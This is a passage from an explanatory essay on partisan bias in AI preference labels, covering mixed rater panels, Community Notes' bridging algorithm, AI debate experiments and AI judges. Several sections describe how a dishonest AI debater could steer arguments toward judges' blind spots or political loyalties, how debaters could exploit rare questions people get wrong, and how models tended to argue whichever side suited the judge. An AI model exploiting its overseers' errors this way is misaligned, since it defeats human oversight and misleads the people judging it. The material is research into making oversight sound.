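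On questions of value, there is no correct answer to pay raters for, and asking them to be accurate could make them think the developer wants a particular opinion. Blinding and swaps can still expose double standards, but raters may have principled reasons to treat two cases differently. For example, a rater might think a chatbot should be freer to mock the party in government than a small party with no power. A swap test would record this as bias, and a developer who averaged the two labels would overrule the rater's opinion without correcting any mistake.

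## Does a politically mixed panel cancel the bias?

A developer can also try to cancel out raters' biases, rather than reduce each one, by giving every item to several raters with different politics and combining their judgments. This works for errors that pull in opposite directions, but not for errors that both sides make. Some ways of combining the judgments also reward a vague answer over an accurate one.

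### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet published the classic argument for trusting a panel in 1785. Suppose a group votes between two answers, one of which is correct. Every voter has the same chance p of being right, p is above 50%, and the voters' errors are independent. Then a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. For five voters,

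probability that the majority is right = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵,

where the three terms cover exactly three, four and five voters being right. If p is 70%, the majority is right 84% of the time.

Independence is a demanding condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that people who never speak to each other can still make correlated errors, because they have seen the same evidence or share the same assumptions. Party loyalty can also correlate errors. If one Democratic rater gets an item wrong because the truth is unwelcome to Democrats, other Democratic raters are more likely to get it wrong too.

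The theorem also applies only to questions that have a correct answer. A vote may be a fair way to decide how a chatbot should discuss abortion, but the theorem gives no reason to think the majority's answer is correct.

### Five raters from one party, or from two

In this hypothetical case, raters are right 70% of the time when the correct answer suits their side and 40% of the time when it doesn't. Their errors are otherwise independent. The table shows how often they would be right, alone or by majority vote.

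| | Truth suits the left | Truth suits the right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One left-wing rater | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| Five left-wing raters | 84% | 32% | 58% |
| Three left-wing and two right-wing raters | 66% | 54% | 60% |

The mixed panel is barely more accurate on average than the one-party panel, but its accuracy depends far less on which side the correct answer favours. The accuracy gap between items that favour one side and items that favour the other falls from 52 points to 12. Giving each party the fifth seat equally often would remove the remaining gap over many items.

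When the correct answer is unwelcome to its party, a one-party panel does worse than a single member would. Most members tend to get these items wrong, and majority voting amplifies that tendency.

The difference is much bigger with larger panels. With 101 left-wing raters, the majority would almost always be right when the truth suited the left but only about 2% of the time when it didn't, averaging 51%. With 51 raters from one side and 50 from the other, the majority would be right about 85% of the time on both kinds of item. So mixing a small panel mainly spreads the errors more evenly across the two kinds of item, while mixing a large one also makes errors much rarer.

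The large mixed panel does well because its members are right 55% of the time on average, whichever side the truth suits. If unwelcome items were harder and raters got only 20% of them right, that average would fall to 45%, and a mixed panel of 101 would be right only about 12% of the time. A large mixed panel will usually be wrong on questions that one side gets wrong more often than the other gets right.

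### Balanced crowds and professional fact-checkers

In two experiments, 1,980 Americans rated how much they trusted 60 news sources. Democrats and Republicans differed a lot, but both rated mainstream outlets well above sites that publish fake or extremely partisan news. With the two parties weighted equally, the crowd's ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers.

Judging a publisher's reputation is easier than judging one of its stories. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) used 207 articles that Facebook's systems had picked out, partly for being likely to mislead. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article. The 1,128 Americans in the crowd each rated 20 articles after reading only the headline and opening lines, and spent about 36 seconds on each rating.

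The fact-checkers' ratings correlated with one another at 0.62 on average. The ratings of a balanced crowd of eight people who could see the publisher's name correlated with the average fact-checker rating at 0.58, which was not significantly different from 0.62. A crowd of 22 reached 0.66. The crowds agreed with the fact-checkers about as well on political articles as on others, although the fact-checkers agreed less with one another on political articles (0.56) than on others (0.69).

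This comparison slightly favors the crowd, because an average of three fact-checkers is less noisy than a single one and so easier to agree with. By a rough calculation, the crowd of 22 would correlate at about 0.57 with any one fact-checker, which is still impressive for people who did no research.

Allen and colleagues also compared pairs of articles, one that most of the fact-checkers had called true and one that they hadn't. A balanced crowd of 26 rated the true one higher 86% of the time. The figure was at least 90% when the fact-checkers were unanimous about the articles and below 80% when they disagreed.

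It is less clear that political balance made the crowds perform well. All-Democrat crowds agreed with the fact-checkers about as well as balanced crowds did, and all-Republican crowds agreed less. But overall agreement could hide a Democratic bias on the few articles that Democrats didn't want to believe. The fact-checkers might also share that bias, and Allen and colleagues cite a poll in which 70% of Republicans thought fact-checkers were biased. Balance might therefore improve people's trust in the verdicts more than it improves the verdicts' measured accuracy.

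A crowd of ten raters cost about 90 cents per article. A developer could hardly afford ten raters for every item, but could afford them for the small share that is political.

### What volunteers choose to check

Allen and colleagues assigned articles to people at random, whereas volunteers on Twitter's Birdwatch, which later became Community Notes on X, choose which posts to correct and which corrections to rate. In *Birds of a feather don't fact-check each other* (2022), Allen, Cameron Martel and David Rand studied how partisanship affects those choices. Martel (2024) summarises this study and similar work by others as finding that participants in such systems are more likely to flag posts from the other side and to rate a fact-check highly when it comes from their own.

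Still, partisans seem to have looked for the other side's mistakes and mostly found real ones. MIT Sloan reports that professional fact-checkers examined 57 of the tweets that Birdwatch users had flagged as misleading, and for 86% of them, at least one fact-checker agreed. Requiring only one to agree is a generous standard, given how often fact-checkers disagree.

If one side has more volunteers, though, the other side's mistakes will get more attention. A developer can avoid this by assigning items to its raters instead of letting them choose.

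### How Community Notes discounts partisan votes

If Community Notes published whatever most raters liked, the larger side would decide. It uses bridging-based ranking instead, which favours items that people on different sides approve of. The algorithm, which *Birdwatch* introduced in *Birdwatch* (2022), predicts each person's vote on each note. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the formula as

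predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

Here μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful, and i_u is how generous this rater is. The last term, the viewpoint term, multiplies the rater's position, f_u, by the note's position, f_n, so it is positive when they are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note's intercept, i_n, measures how helpful people find the note once the model has accounted for their viewpoints. X publishes a note if i_n is at least 0.40 and marks it as unhelpful if i_n is −0.08 or lower. Notes in between need more ratings.

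Suppose μ is 0.30, all raters are equally generous, and left-wing raters cast 80% of the votes. The model places left-wing raters at −1 and right-wing raters at +1.

| | Left-wing approval | Right-wing approval | Share of all votes | Intercept (i_n) | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divisive note | 90% | 10% | 74% | 0.20 | No |
| Bridging note | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.40 | Yes |

The divisive note gets more votes, but its position of −0.4 accounts for its popularity on the left. The total is 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.40 = 0.90 for a left-wing rater and 0.30 + 0.20 − 0.40 = 0.10 for a right-wing rater. The bridging note has a position of zero, so the intercept has to account for its support.

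The real algorithm penalizes large values for all these numbers, and the penalty is five times heavier on the intercepts than on the positions. The model therefore attributes votes to viewpoint where possible, and a note needs support across viewpoints to get a high intercept.

*Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains that the algorithm learns whichever viewpoints best account for differences in how people vote, rather than asking them about their politics. The midpoint of the resulting scale therefore need not lie halfway between the parties. If one party has far more raters, the midpoint could end up closer to that party, and the algorithm would correct only part of the imbalance.

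Requiring support from both sides means that fewer notes appear, and that they appear later. A note stays hidden until enough people have rated it, and a note that only one side likes may never appear, even if it is correct. In the data behind the original algorithm, the median note had ten ratings, all from volunteers who happened to come across it.

Approval from both sides isn't the same as accuracy either, though the two seem related. *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* reports that raters find notes more helpful when they cite unbiased sources. In *Trust the crowd*, an experiment with 102 people, Vu and Saling (2026) found that crowdsourced and expert fact-checks both made people less confident in misinformation. That shows that readers take such notes seriously, but not how often the published notes are right.

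### Could bridging clean up preference labels?

The same mathematics works for other kinds of vote. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) applies it to whether Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders agreed with various statements. For preference labels, a developer could add a viewpoint term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

probability of choosing A over B = σ(r_A − r_B + f_u × (f_A − f_B)).

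The earlier version of this formula, which had a term for loyalty, assumed that the developer knew each rater's politics. In this version, the model infers them from the labels. The developer would then train the language model on the scores r, without the viewpoint term.

To do this, the developer has to know which rater gave which label. Raters also need to judge many of the same items, or the model can't distinguish an unusual rater from a divisive answer. The Birdwatch data had an average of 18 ratings per note and 38 per rater, whereas a preference dataset may have only one label per pair of answers.

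The viewpoint that the model learns may also have nothing to do with politics. On Community Notes, where most of the arguments are political, the main division is plausibly between left and right. Raters of chatbot answers might disagree more about answer length than about politics. The model would then correct for length preferences and leave the partisan bias in the scores. X's version allows only one dimension of disagreement, which according to *Two Fault Lines* (2026) is meant to stop the model from fitting noise. A developer could avoid this problem by fitting the model to political items only, or by asking raters for their politics.

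If the developer does know everyone's politics, a simpler method is max-min agreement, which scores each answer by its approval rate in the group that likes it least. But this could be a bad way to judge facts, such as when a chatbot has to say what the research shows about a claim that the right dislikes.

| | Left-wing approval | Right-wing approval | Average of the two | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
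| Accurate answer | 90% | 40% | 65% | 40% |
| Vague answer | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The accurate answer has the higher average score across the two sides, but the vague answer wins under max-min agreement. With the same μ as before, X's algorithm would publish neither, since their intercepts would be 0.35 and 0.30. Withholding a true note leaves a misleading post uncorrected. But a chatbot has to say something, and a developer who rewarded it for the answer that nobody minds would teach it to be vague whenever one party rejects the evidence.

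On a question of value, the developer may want an answer that both sides can accept. Max-min agreement lets either side veto an answer, which is reasonable when a chatbot is describing the arguments over abortion but not when it is reporting last year's murder rate. For factual items, averaging the two sides' ratings seems safer, and checking against known answers is better still.

### A jury for debates between AI systems

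Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at UK AISI, has proposed using juries in debate, an oversight method where two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person picks the winner. In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) argued that debate is vulnerable when the judge makes systematic errors, because the debaters can steer their arguments towards the judge's blind spots. If the judge distrusts anything that reflects well on the opposing political party, a debater defending the false answer could win by making the true one sound like that party's talking point.

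Voudouris proposes a partial remedy called debate-by-jury, in which several people judge the debate. Like Condorcet's theorem, it relies on the jurors' errors being fairly uncorrelated. If the jurors share a bias, combining their verdicts can amplify it, as happened with the five left-wing raters on unwelcome items. The proposal has some early experimental support. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), combining several judges' votes produced the most accurate human verdicts.

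Choosing jurors from both parties should make partisan appeals less useful to a dishonest debater, because an argument that flatters the left will probably put off the right. But a capable debater would have a reason to look for weaknesses that all the jurors share, including some unrelated to politics. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had people judge debates about detective stories. The judges were right 63% of the time when the side with the correct answer spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. If five jurors each had those chances and heard the speeches in the same order, their majority would be right 73% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 33% when it spoke second. Showing some jurors the speeches in the opposite order would help, just as mixing the parties helps with political bias.

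### Mistakes that both parties make

A developer can only balance a bias it knows about and that some raters don't share. In the COVID-19 experiment described earlier, 91% of people misread one version of the table about dry coughs. If five people who were each that likely to misread it took a vote, the majority would be right less than 1% of the time, whatever their politics. UK AISI includes moral blind spots among the systematic errors people could pass on to a model, and people on the left and right could share those too.

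Shared errors are also harder to notice. If the parties disagree about a factual item, the developer knows that somebody is wrong and can look into it, but a mistake made by both looks like consensus, and bridging would give the wrong answer a high score.

More sophisticated ways of counting the votes may not help much either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges was worth only about two independent ones. Even when they used the correct answers to help combine the votes, established methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy Condorcet's theorem predicts for independent judges. People may be less alike than AI models, but a human panel also has no correct vote to count if nobody on it has noticed the mistake. Hidden test items with known answers would reveal some of these errors, and so would raters who know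 the subject.

### Who is in the pool

A developer who wants politically mixed panels has to assign raters by party, because random draws often produce lopsided panels. If five raters are drawn at random from a pool split evenly between two parties, 38% of panels will have at most one member from one of the parties. If the pool is 80% left-wing, about a third of panels will have no right-wing member.

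The developer could also give the smaller party's votes more weight. If 80 left-wing and 20 right-wing raters judge an item and each side counts equally, the result is about as precise as one from 64 raters split evenly, which is a tolerable loss. The larger risk is that the 20 right-wing raters aren't typical of conservatives. Two-thirds of the people in Allen and colleagues' crowd had a degree, and their average age was 35. Conservatives who do paid tasks online may likewise be younger and more educated than other conservatives.

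Members of the same party also don't necessarily think alike. In Pandita and colleagues' study of YouTube comments, Republicans agreed with one another slightly less than they agreed with everyone else, so a single Republican on a panel represents other Republicans poorly. A panel of Democrats and Republicans also leaves out independents, who may have the least reason to misread the evidence.

Allen and colleagues add that a politically balanced crowd is easy to assemble in the United States because its two parties are about the same size. Where one group greatly outnumbers another, an unweighted average could let the majority rate false claims about the minority as true. Giving each group equal weight would prevent that, but someone has to decide which groups to use, and Democrats and Republicans would be an odd choice for a chatbot with users in dozens of countries.

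## Does debate between AI systems help a judge who starts out wrong?

An argument might correct a mistake that every member of a panel makes, which a vote can't do. A judge who starts out wrong and watches two AI systems debate will always hear the case against their own view. In two experiments, people became more accurate after watching debates. Compared with a single AI adviser, debate misled fewer of the judges who started out right but didn't correct more of those who started out wrong. Neither experiment tested a belief that a judge would feel disloyal giving up.

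### How a debate works

Irving and Askell (2019) describe the basic version of debate in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. Two AI models defend different answers to a question, taking turns to argue and rebut, and a human judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One model's win is the other's loss, so a developer can train both to win, much as companies have trained AI systems to play Go. The hope is that honesty is the winning strategy, because a liar's opponent can expose the lie.

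In their example, someone is choosing between holidays in Alaska and Bali. The model arguing for Alaska says the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The other model replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and its opponent has no answer. The traveller may never have thought about passports, but can follow the exchange and check how long an expedited one takes. If the model arguing for Alaska is good at predicting which arguments will win, the arguments it left out were probably no better than the one it chose. A short debate can therefore replace a much longer investigation.

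Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for an assigned answer while the judge asks questions. The assigned answer is wrong about half the time, and no opponent points out the adviser's errors. Someone rating a single chatbot's answer is in much the same position as this judge, except that a good chatbot is right more than half the time.

### A threshold for judges

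Irving and Askell argue that debate amplifies a judge's existing strengths and weaknesses. A biased judge who is willing to adjust can become less biased, because the honest debater points out the bias. But a judge who accepts misleading evidence for a favourite belief, and won't listen to why the evidence is misleading, rewards the models for supplying more of it. Irving and Askell therefore expect debate to improve the verdicts of judges above some threshold of ability and worsen the verdicts of those below it.

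Suppose a handgun ban does lower crime, but Bill and Carol, the two raters from the section on measurement, both think there is only a 10% chance that it does. In each round of a debate, the honest debater offers evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of the claim, and the dishonest debater offers evidence with a ratio of 2 against it. Bill gives both arguments their proper weight, so his odds that the claim is true double every round. Carol accepts the argument she likes and dismisses the other by finding some flaw in it, so her odds halve.

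| Belief that the claim is true | Before | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill | 10% | 18% | 47% | 78% |
| Carol | 10% | 5% | 1.4% | 0.3% |

The threshold in this example is a ratio of 2. A judge who gave the honest argument that ratio instead of 4 would stay at 10% however long the debate lasted.

Irving and Askell caution that the threshold model "is only intuition". There may be a wide middle range of judges whom debate neither clearly helps nor clearly harms. The threshold could also vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall below it on many of them. They don't know whether people are generally good enough judges to exceed it. If identity-protective reasoning works as Kahan describes, the same person could be well above the threshold on passports and below it on gun control.

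### Judges with strong views on COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, came closest to testing debate on a politically charged subject. They surveyed 650 Americans and chose 68 as judges. Half held mainstream scientific views about COVID-19, and half were sceptics who believed the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work.

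The judges assessed claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific papers. For each claim, a judge said whether it was true and how confident they were. The judge then went through three rounds with either two debaters or one adviser and judged the claim again. OpenAI's GPT-4o played every AI role. The judges could ask questions but couldn't read the sources that the models cited. There were 448 debate sessions and 448 adviser sessions.

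| Judges | Correct before and after debate | Correct before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate also made the judges' confidence more realistic. The Brier score measures this as the average squared gap between how confident people are and whether they turn out to be right. Lower is better, and someone who always says "50%" scores 0.25. The judges' score fell from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and rose from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy.

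In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate raised the accuracy of both mainstream judges and sceptics by about 7 percentage points. They emphasise that mainstream judges finished 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy. The advantage for sceptics was only 4.7 points and wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.2). The advantages differ because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate. When a mainstream judge was right and the adviser argued for the wrong answer, the judge gave in 60% of the time, compared with 39% for sceptics. Sceptics may just have been warier of AI advisers. The difference between the two groups' advantages could also be chance (p = 0.13).

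The sceptics scored within about two points of the mainstream group before the debates, so they were hardly judges who started out wrong. They had been recruited for their views on vaccines, masks and the origin of the virus, but many of the claims were about other topics, such as whether men develop more antibodies than women or how flight helped bats evolve protection against viruses. It's hard to see how group loyalty would mislead anyone on those. Other claims were more politically charged, such as the claim that hydroxychloroquine consistently helps patients in hospital. Some might be unwelcome to mainstream judges, for example that homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical ones. Rahman and colleagues split their results by the judge's outlook but not by which outlook each claim favoured, so they can't show whether debate helped people accept answers they disliked.

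Differences between the judges also weaken the comparison with consultancy. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first. Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful. They started out only slightly more accurate, but careful people may benefit more from any kind of help.

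### Judges who didn't know about mirror molecules

Carro and colleagues avoided these problems by having each person judge only one session. They divided 507 participants among five versions of the experiment. The topics were ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror molecules, quantum computers and images of black holes.

Participants first chose between a true and a false general statement, such as whether humans have built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. This split them into two groups of similar size, one with a correct general belief and one with a mistaken one. They then chose between two more specific statements, in this case that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only funded research into them before giving up. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 debated the specific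 statements for three rounds without knowing what the judge believed.

Among the 92 people who answered the same question before and after watching a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Among the 80 who talked to a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, though their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. The debate group had more room to improve because it happened to start 10 points lower.

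Accuracy among the 45 debate judges with a mistaken general belief rose from 20.0% to 44.4%. This was still worse than guessing, and the rise wasn't significant once Carro and colleagues corrected for the number of tests they had run. Another 89 people watched a debate and then answered a different question about the same technology. They got 58.4% right, which Carro and colleagues take as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions. However, this result was not clearly better than guessing, so debate may have changed people's answers without changing the belief behind them.

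### Correcting the wrong or protecting the right

Average accuracy combines how often judges who start out wrong end up right with how often judges who start out right end up wrong. Both rates can be calculated from the two teams' published figures.

| | Began wrong, ended right: debate | Began wrong, ended right: consultancy | Began right, ended wrong: debate | Began right, ended wrong: consultancy |
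|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, mainstream judges | 43% | 42% | 13% | 36% |
| COVID-19 claims, sceptical judges | 46% | 49% | 17% | 25% |
| Unfamiliar technologies, all judges | 35% | 41% | 11% | 44% |

Debate corrected between a third and a half of the judges who began wrong, but an adviser who was right only half the time corrected about as many. Debate did better overall because judges who began with the correct answer were much less likely to abandon it. Judges often give in when they hear only a persuasive case for the wrong answer, whereas in a debate the other model can rebut that case.

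How much this protection helps depends on how often the adviser is wrong. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, judges' final answers were correct 84% of the time when the adviser argued for the truth and 37% of the time when it didn't. If judges reacted the same way to a more reliable adviser, consultancy would match debate's 70.1% accuracy once the adviser was right about 70% of the time. Many AI models would be right more often than that on ordinary factual questions.

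Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested simple oversight methods on people who knew the model was usually but not always right. No method had an overall advantage, but in one of the two studies, showing people arguments for both answers made them more accurate when the model was wrong. Recchia and colleagues recommend checking whether an oversight method beats simply accepting the model's answer. Developers have the strongest case for using debate when a model's errors are rare but serious, or when the model has some reason to mislead.

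### Several judges instead of one

In Carro and colleagues' experiment, human judges were most accurate when their votes were combined. The judges never met as groups, but after collecting the data, the researchers sorted those who had seen the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted their votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by each judge's confidence, accuracy was 45.8% before the debate and 65.3% after it. That final result is only two more correct groups than with a simple majority.

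Accuracy depended heavily on what most group members believed at the start. With weighted voting, groups in which most members started with the correct general belief were right 86% of the time after the debate. In groups where most members started with the mistaken belief, debate raised accuracy from 19% to 44%, so they were still wrong more often than right.

Weighting judges' answers by confidence also works only if confident judges are more often right. Here, among judges who were at least 85 out of 100 confident after a debate, 75% were correct, compared with 61% of all judges. On gun control or immigration, the most confident judges might be the strongest partisans, and the weighting would then give their answers more influence.

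Discussing the question after the debate didn't make people more accurate. In another version, 127 people discussed it in small groups for up to ten minutes. Their accuracy had risen from 52.0% to 63.0% during the debate, and the discussion left it at 62.2% but made them more confident. Another 105 people held the discussion with two AI models that took opposite sides. Their accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance.

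### AI models as judges of debates

Rahman and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge debates in the role of their human participants, giving it each person's age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. These AI judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew about the persona and 77.3% when they didn't. Human judges were right 70.1% of the time, and GPT-4o without a persona was right 69.8% of the time.

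Rahman and colleagues see this as a promising way to supervise AI, but the personas don't seem to have reproduced the people's judgments. An AI judge with a persona agreed with the corresponding person on 66.1% of debates. Given their respective accuracies, the two would agree about 61% of the time even if their errors were unrelated. GPT-4o without a persona agreed with the humans slightly more often, at 67.9%. If the personas had captured how sceptics reason, the AI judges should have made the sceptics' mistakes too. It remains unclear why a persona improved accuracy.

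Carro and colleagues got mixed results with AI judges. Models with no assigned belief usually answered correctly even without debate. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but seemed to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop wasn't quite statistically significant. The researchers then instructed the models to hold the false general belief, to imitate judges who start out wrong.

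| AI judge told to hold a false belief | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13% | 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17% | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% | 20% |

Like Carol, GPT-5.2 and probably Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate when given both sides' arguments. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved but were still wrong 73% and 80% of the time. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, fell from 45% to 14%. The order of the arguments also strongly affected small models. Gemma-3-4B, with no assigned belief, was right 68% of the time when the correct side came first and 27% when it came second.

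Adding more AI judges didn't reliably help either, as panels of seven did no better than panels of three. When copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate in groups of three, a judge who alone held the right belief abandoned the correct answer 26% of the time, while a judge who alone held the wrong belief adopted the correct answer only 18% of the time. Discussion did improve panels of seven that mixed different models and personas, from 58.3% to 64.3%.

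The prompt asked these models to answer from an assigned point of view, but to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that stuck to the false belief may have just given more weight to the first instruction, rather than defending a belief of its own. So the table is weaker evidence that AI models protect an identity than that an AI judge can be hard to correct once a developer has given it a point of view.

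### A debate that allows for the judge's mistakes

Some researchers are trying to design debates that still work when the judge is sometimes wrong. They start from recursive debate, in which the debaters break a complex problem into simpler ones (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*). People then have to answer only the small questions at the end, such as whether a study's comparison group was suitable.

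*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) assumes that people get at most a small fraction ε of these questions wrong, but that nobody knows which ones. One debater defends a claim and the other challenges it. The challenger may replace the human's answers to any set of questions up to that fraction with answers of its choice, so the defender wins only if its argument would survive any set of errors of that size. An argument with enough independent support would survive, but one that rests entirely on one study would fail, because the challenger could overrule the human on whether that study is sound.

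This result applies to debaters with unlimited computing power, and Irving isn't sure how much of it holds for real ones. It's also unclear whether the fraction refers to the questions people ordinarily answer or to those that come up in debates between trained models. Irving warns that a low error rate on ordinary questions doesn't guarantee safety, since debaters may steer towards the unusual questions that people get wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes a similar danger in AI-generated research, where training concentrates mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them.

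When judges share a political bias, whether a judge stays within the error limit ε depends on how many of the questions are political. Suppose ε is 3%, and a judge gets 30% of political questions wrong but only 1% of others. If 5% of ordinary questions are political, the judge is wrong about 2.5% of the time, within the limit. In a debate about gun control, 60% of the small questions might be political, and the judge would then be wrong about 18% of the time, six times the limit.

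Applying the 3% to ordinary questions instead would give the challenger too much power. Questions about gun control probably make up far less than 3% of the questions people are asked, so the challenger could overrule the judge on all of them, and the defender couldn't establish any claim that depended on them, even a true one. Wei Dai makes a similar objection in the comments on *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, using a problem from computer science. The questions relevant to any one problem are a tiny share of all possible questions.

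Dai also asks how anyone could measure ε when the right answers are unknown. Irving replies that teams of experts with more time could recheck some of the answers. Alternatively, a developer could raise ε until the debates stop producing useful results, then lower it a little. Neither method is very reassuring for political questions, because a team of experts may share the original judge's politics, and the second method sets ε by whether the system stays useful, without measuring how often people are wrong.

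Politically biased errors also tend to favour the same side. A judge who slightly undervalues each of ten studies because they help the other party makes ten small mistakes that add up. The forum version of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that debate may fail because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence. Correlated errors in judging that evidence would make the problem worse.

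### Mistaken judges and loyal judges

The experiments show that people can follow an argument between two AI models and change their minds for the better. Debate can't help with political questions unless people can do this. But the experiments are only weak evidence that debate would correct a belief tied to someone's political group, because they made it easy for participants to change their minds.

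Carro and colleagues deliberately avoided politically polarised topics, partly because they wanted judges with weak prior beliefs. Someone who doubts that astronomers have photographed a black hole won't lose friends by learning that they have, so, like Bill, they need only better evidence. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may help most when it gives judges information they lack, and less when it has to change a belief they already hold. This would also explain the strong results in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), where the debaters could read a story that the judges couldn't. According to Rahman and colleagues, human judges in that experiment were up to 88% accurate.

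Carol's error doesn't come from a lack of information, and debate could make it easier for her to stay wrong. When a study is unwelcome, an articulate AI model will find a flaw in it for her, which she would otherwise have to do herself.

The nearest evidence comes from judges in Rahman and colleagues' experiment who were confident in wrong answers. Debate corrected 62% of the wrong answers that judges had given with low confidence, but only 33% of those given with high confidence. Consultancy corrected 42% of the high-confidence errors, though the difference between it and debate could be due to chance. Confidence isn't the same as group loyalty, since people can be sure of things that no group cares about. But partisans are often very sure of their facts, and if strong conviction alone makes debate less effective, group loyalty is unlikely to make it more effective.

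Debaters might also learn to appeal to the judge's politics. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) gave models 145 moral and other subjective questions, described a judge whose character clashed with the model's own view, and let the model choose which side to argue. The models tended to pick the side that suited the judge. These questions had no right answers, so nobody could say whether the resulting verdicts were better or worse. On a factual question, the same habit would give the side the judge already favours the more willing advocate. The two main experiments didn't train their debaters to win, so they don't show what a model would do after training on thousands of debates in front of partisan judges.

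Guess and Coppock's repeat of the death-penalty experiment gives some reason for optimism, because people rated unwelcome studies as poor but still moved towards the studies' conclusions. If judges of political debates do the same, their beliefs will be more accurate than their opinions of the debaters, so it would matter which of the two a developer asks for. In Irving and Askell's version, the judge picks the debater who gave the better information, which invites a partisan to rate the unwelcome side lower. Judges in both experiments instead had to say which answer was true, which seems the better question for political facts.

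## Would AI judges remove the problem?

A developer could also replace human judges with an AI model. A model has no friendships that depend on agreeing with a political party, and it doesn't seem to reason the way partisans do unless someone assigns it a political persona. But it can still favor one side, and every copy of the same model will have the same bias.

### How a model gives feedback

In AI feedback methods such as Constitutional AI, a developer gives its written principles, a user's request and two possible answers to a judge model. If the request is about gun control, the principle might be to prefer the answer that describes each side's view in words that side would accept. The judge model outputs "A" or "B". The developer can often also read the probability of each output, so a label can record an 80% preference for A instead of only recording that A was preferred. The labels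 then train a reward model as human labels would, or the developer uses the judge's scores directly in training.

People's politics can get into this process before the judge sees a single answer. The judge learned from text that people wrote. *Beyond Western Politics* (2025) found that six leading models, from different developers, all had associations that favoured Democrats over Republicans. The bias was stronger with neutral prompts than with adversarial ones, which suggests that careful wording of the judge's instructions won't remove it. (Pre-training text is the obvious source, but later training could also have contributed.)

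People also write the principles. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists some traits that the company rewards in training. One is to avoid strong partisan stances on complex issues where "reasonable people can disagree". Somebody has to decide which issues those are, and a liberal and a conservative might choose different ones.

The writers may be under political pressure too. Fortune (2025) reports that President Trump barred federal agencies from buying AI systems that sacrifice accuracy to "ideological agendas", in an order that named diversity initiatives as a threat. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* describes feedback sessions with users and civil society groups from across the political spectrum, but the company chooses whom to invite and what to do with their advice.

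Finally, a developer may check the AI judge against human labels. If those labels are partisan, the judge that agrees with them most often may do so because it shares the raters' bias.

### Rerunning the human experiments on models

Replacing people with models would achieve little if the models had picked up motivated reasoning from human writing. Pate, He and colleagues (2026) tested models for such reasoning in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, repeating four political experiments on ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Mistral and Qwen. The original experiments used 8,558 people.

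In the first experiment, on an energy law, people agreed with their party more when they expected to have to justify their party affiliation. In the second, politicised claims about the science lowered support for fracking and carbon nanotubes, and warnings and corrections restored it. In the third, on oil drilling and an immigration bill, people followed their party only after reading that the parties were polarised. The fourth varied party endorsements, polarisation and how much a tax or education proposal would affect the participant.

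Pate and colleagues gave each model the original texts and questions, then compared its average answers in each version of an experiment with the human averages. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the model and the people rank the versions in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Of the 22 correlations they could calculate, only three were clearly above zero, and the highest was 0.53. Asking models to explain their reasoning didn't make their answers more like people's.

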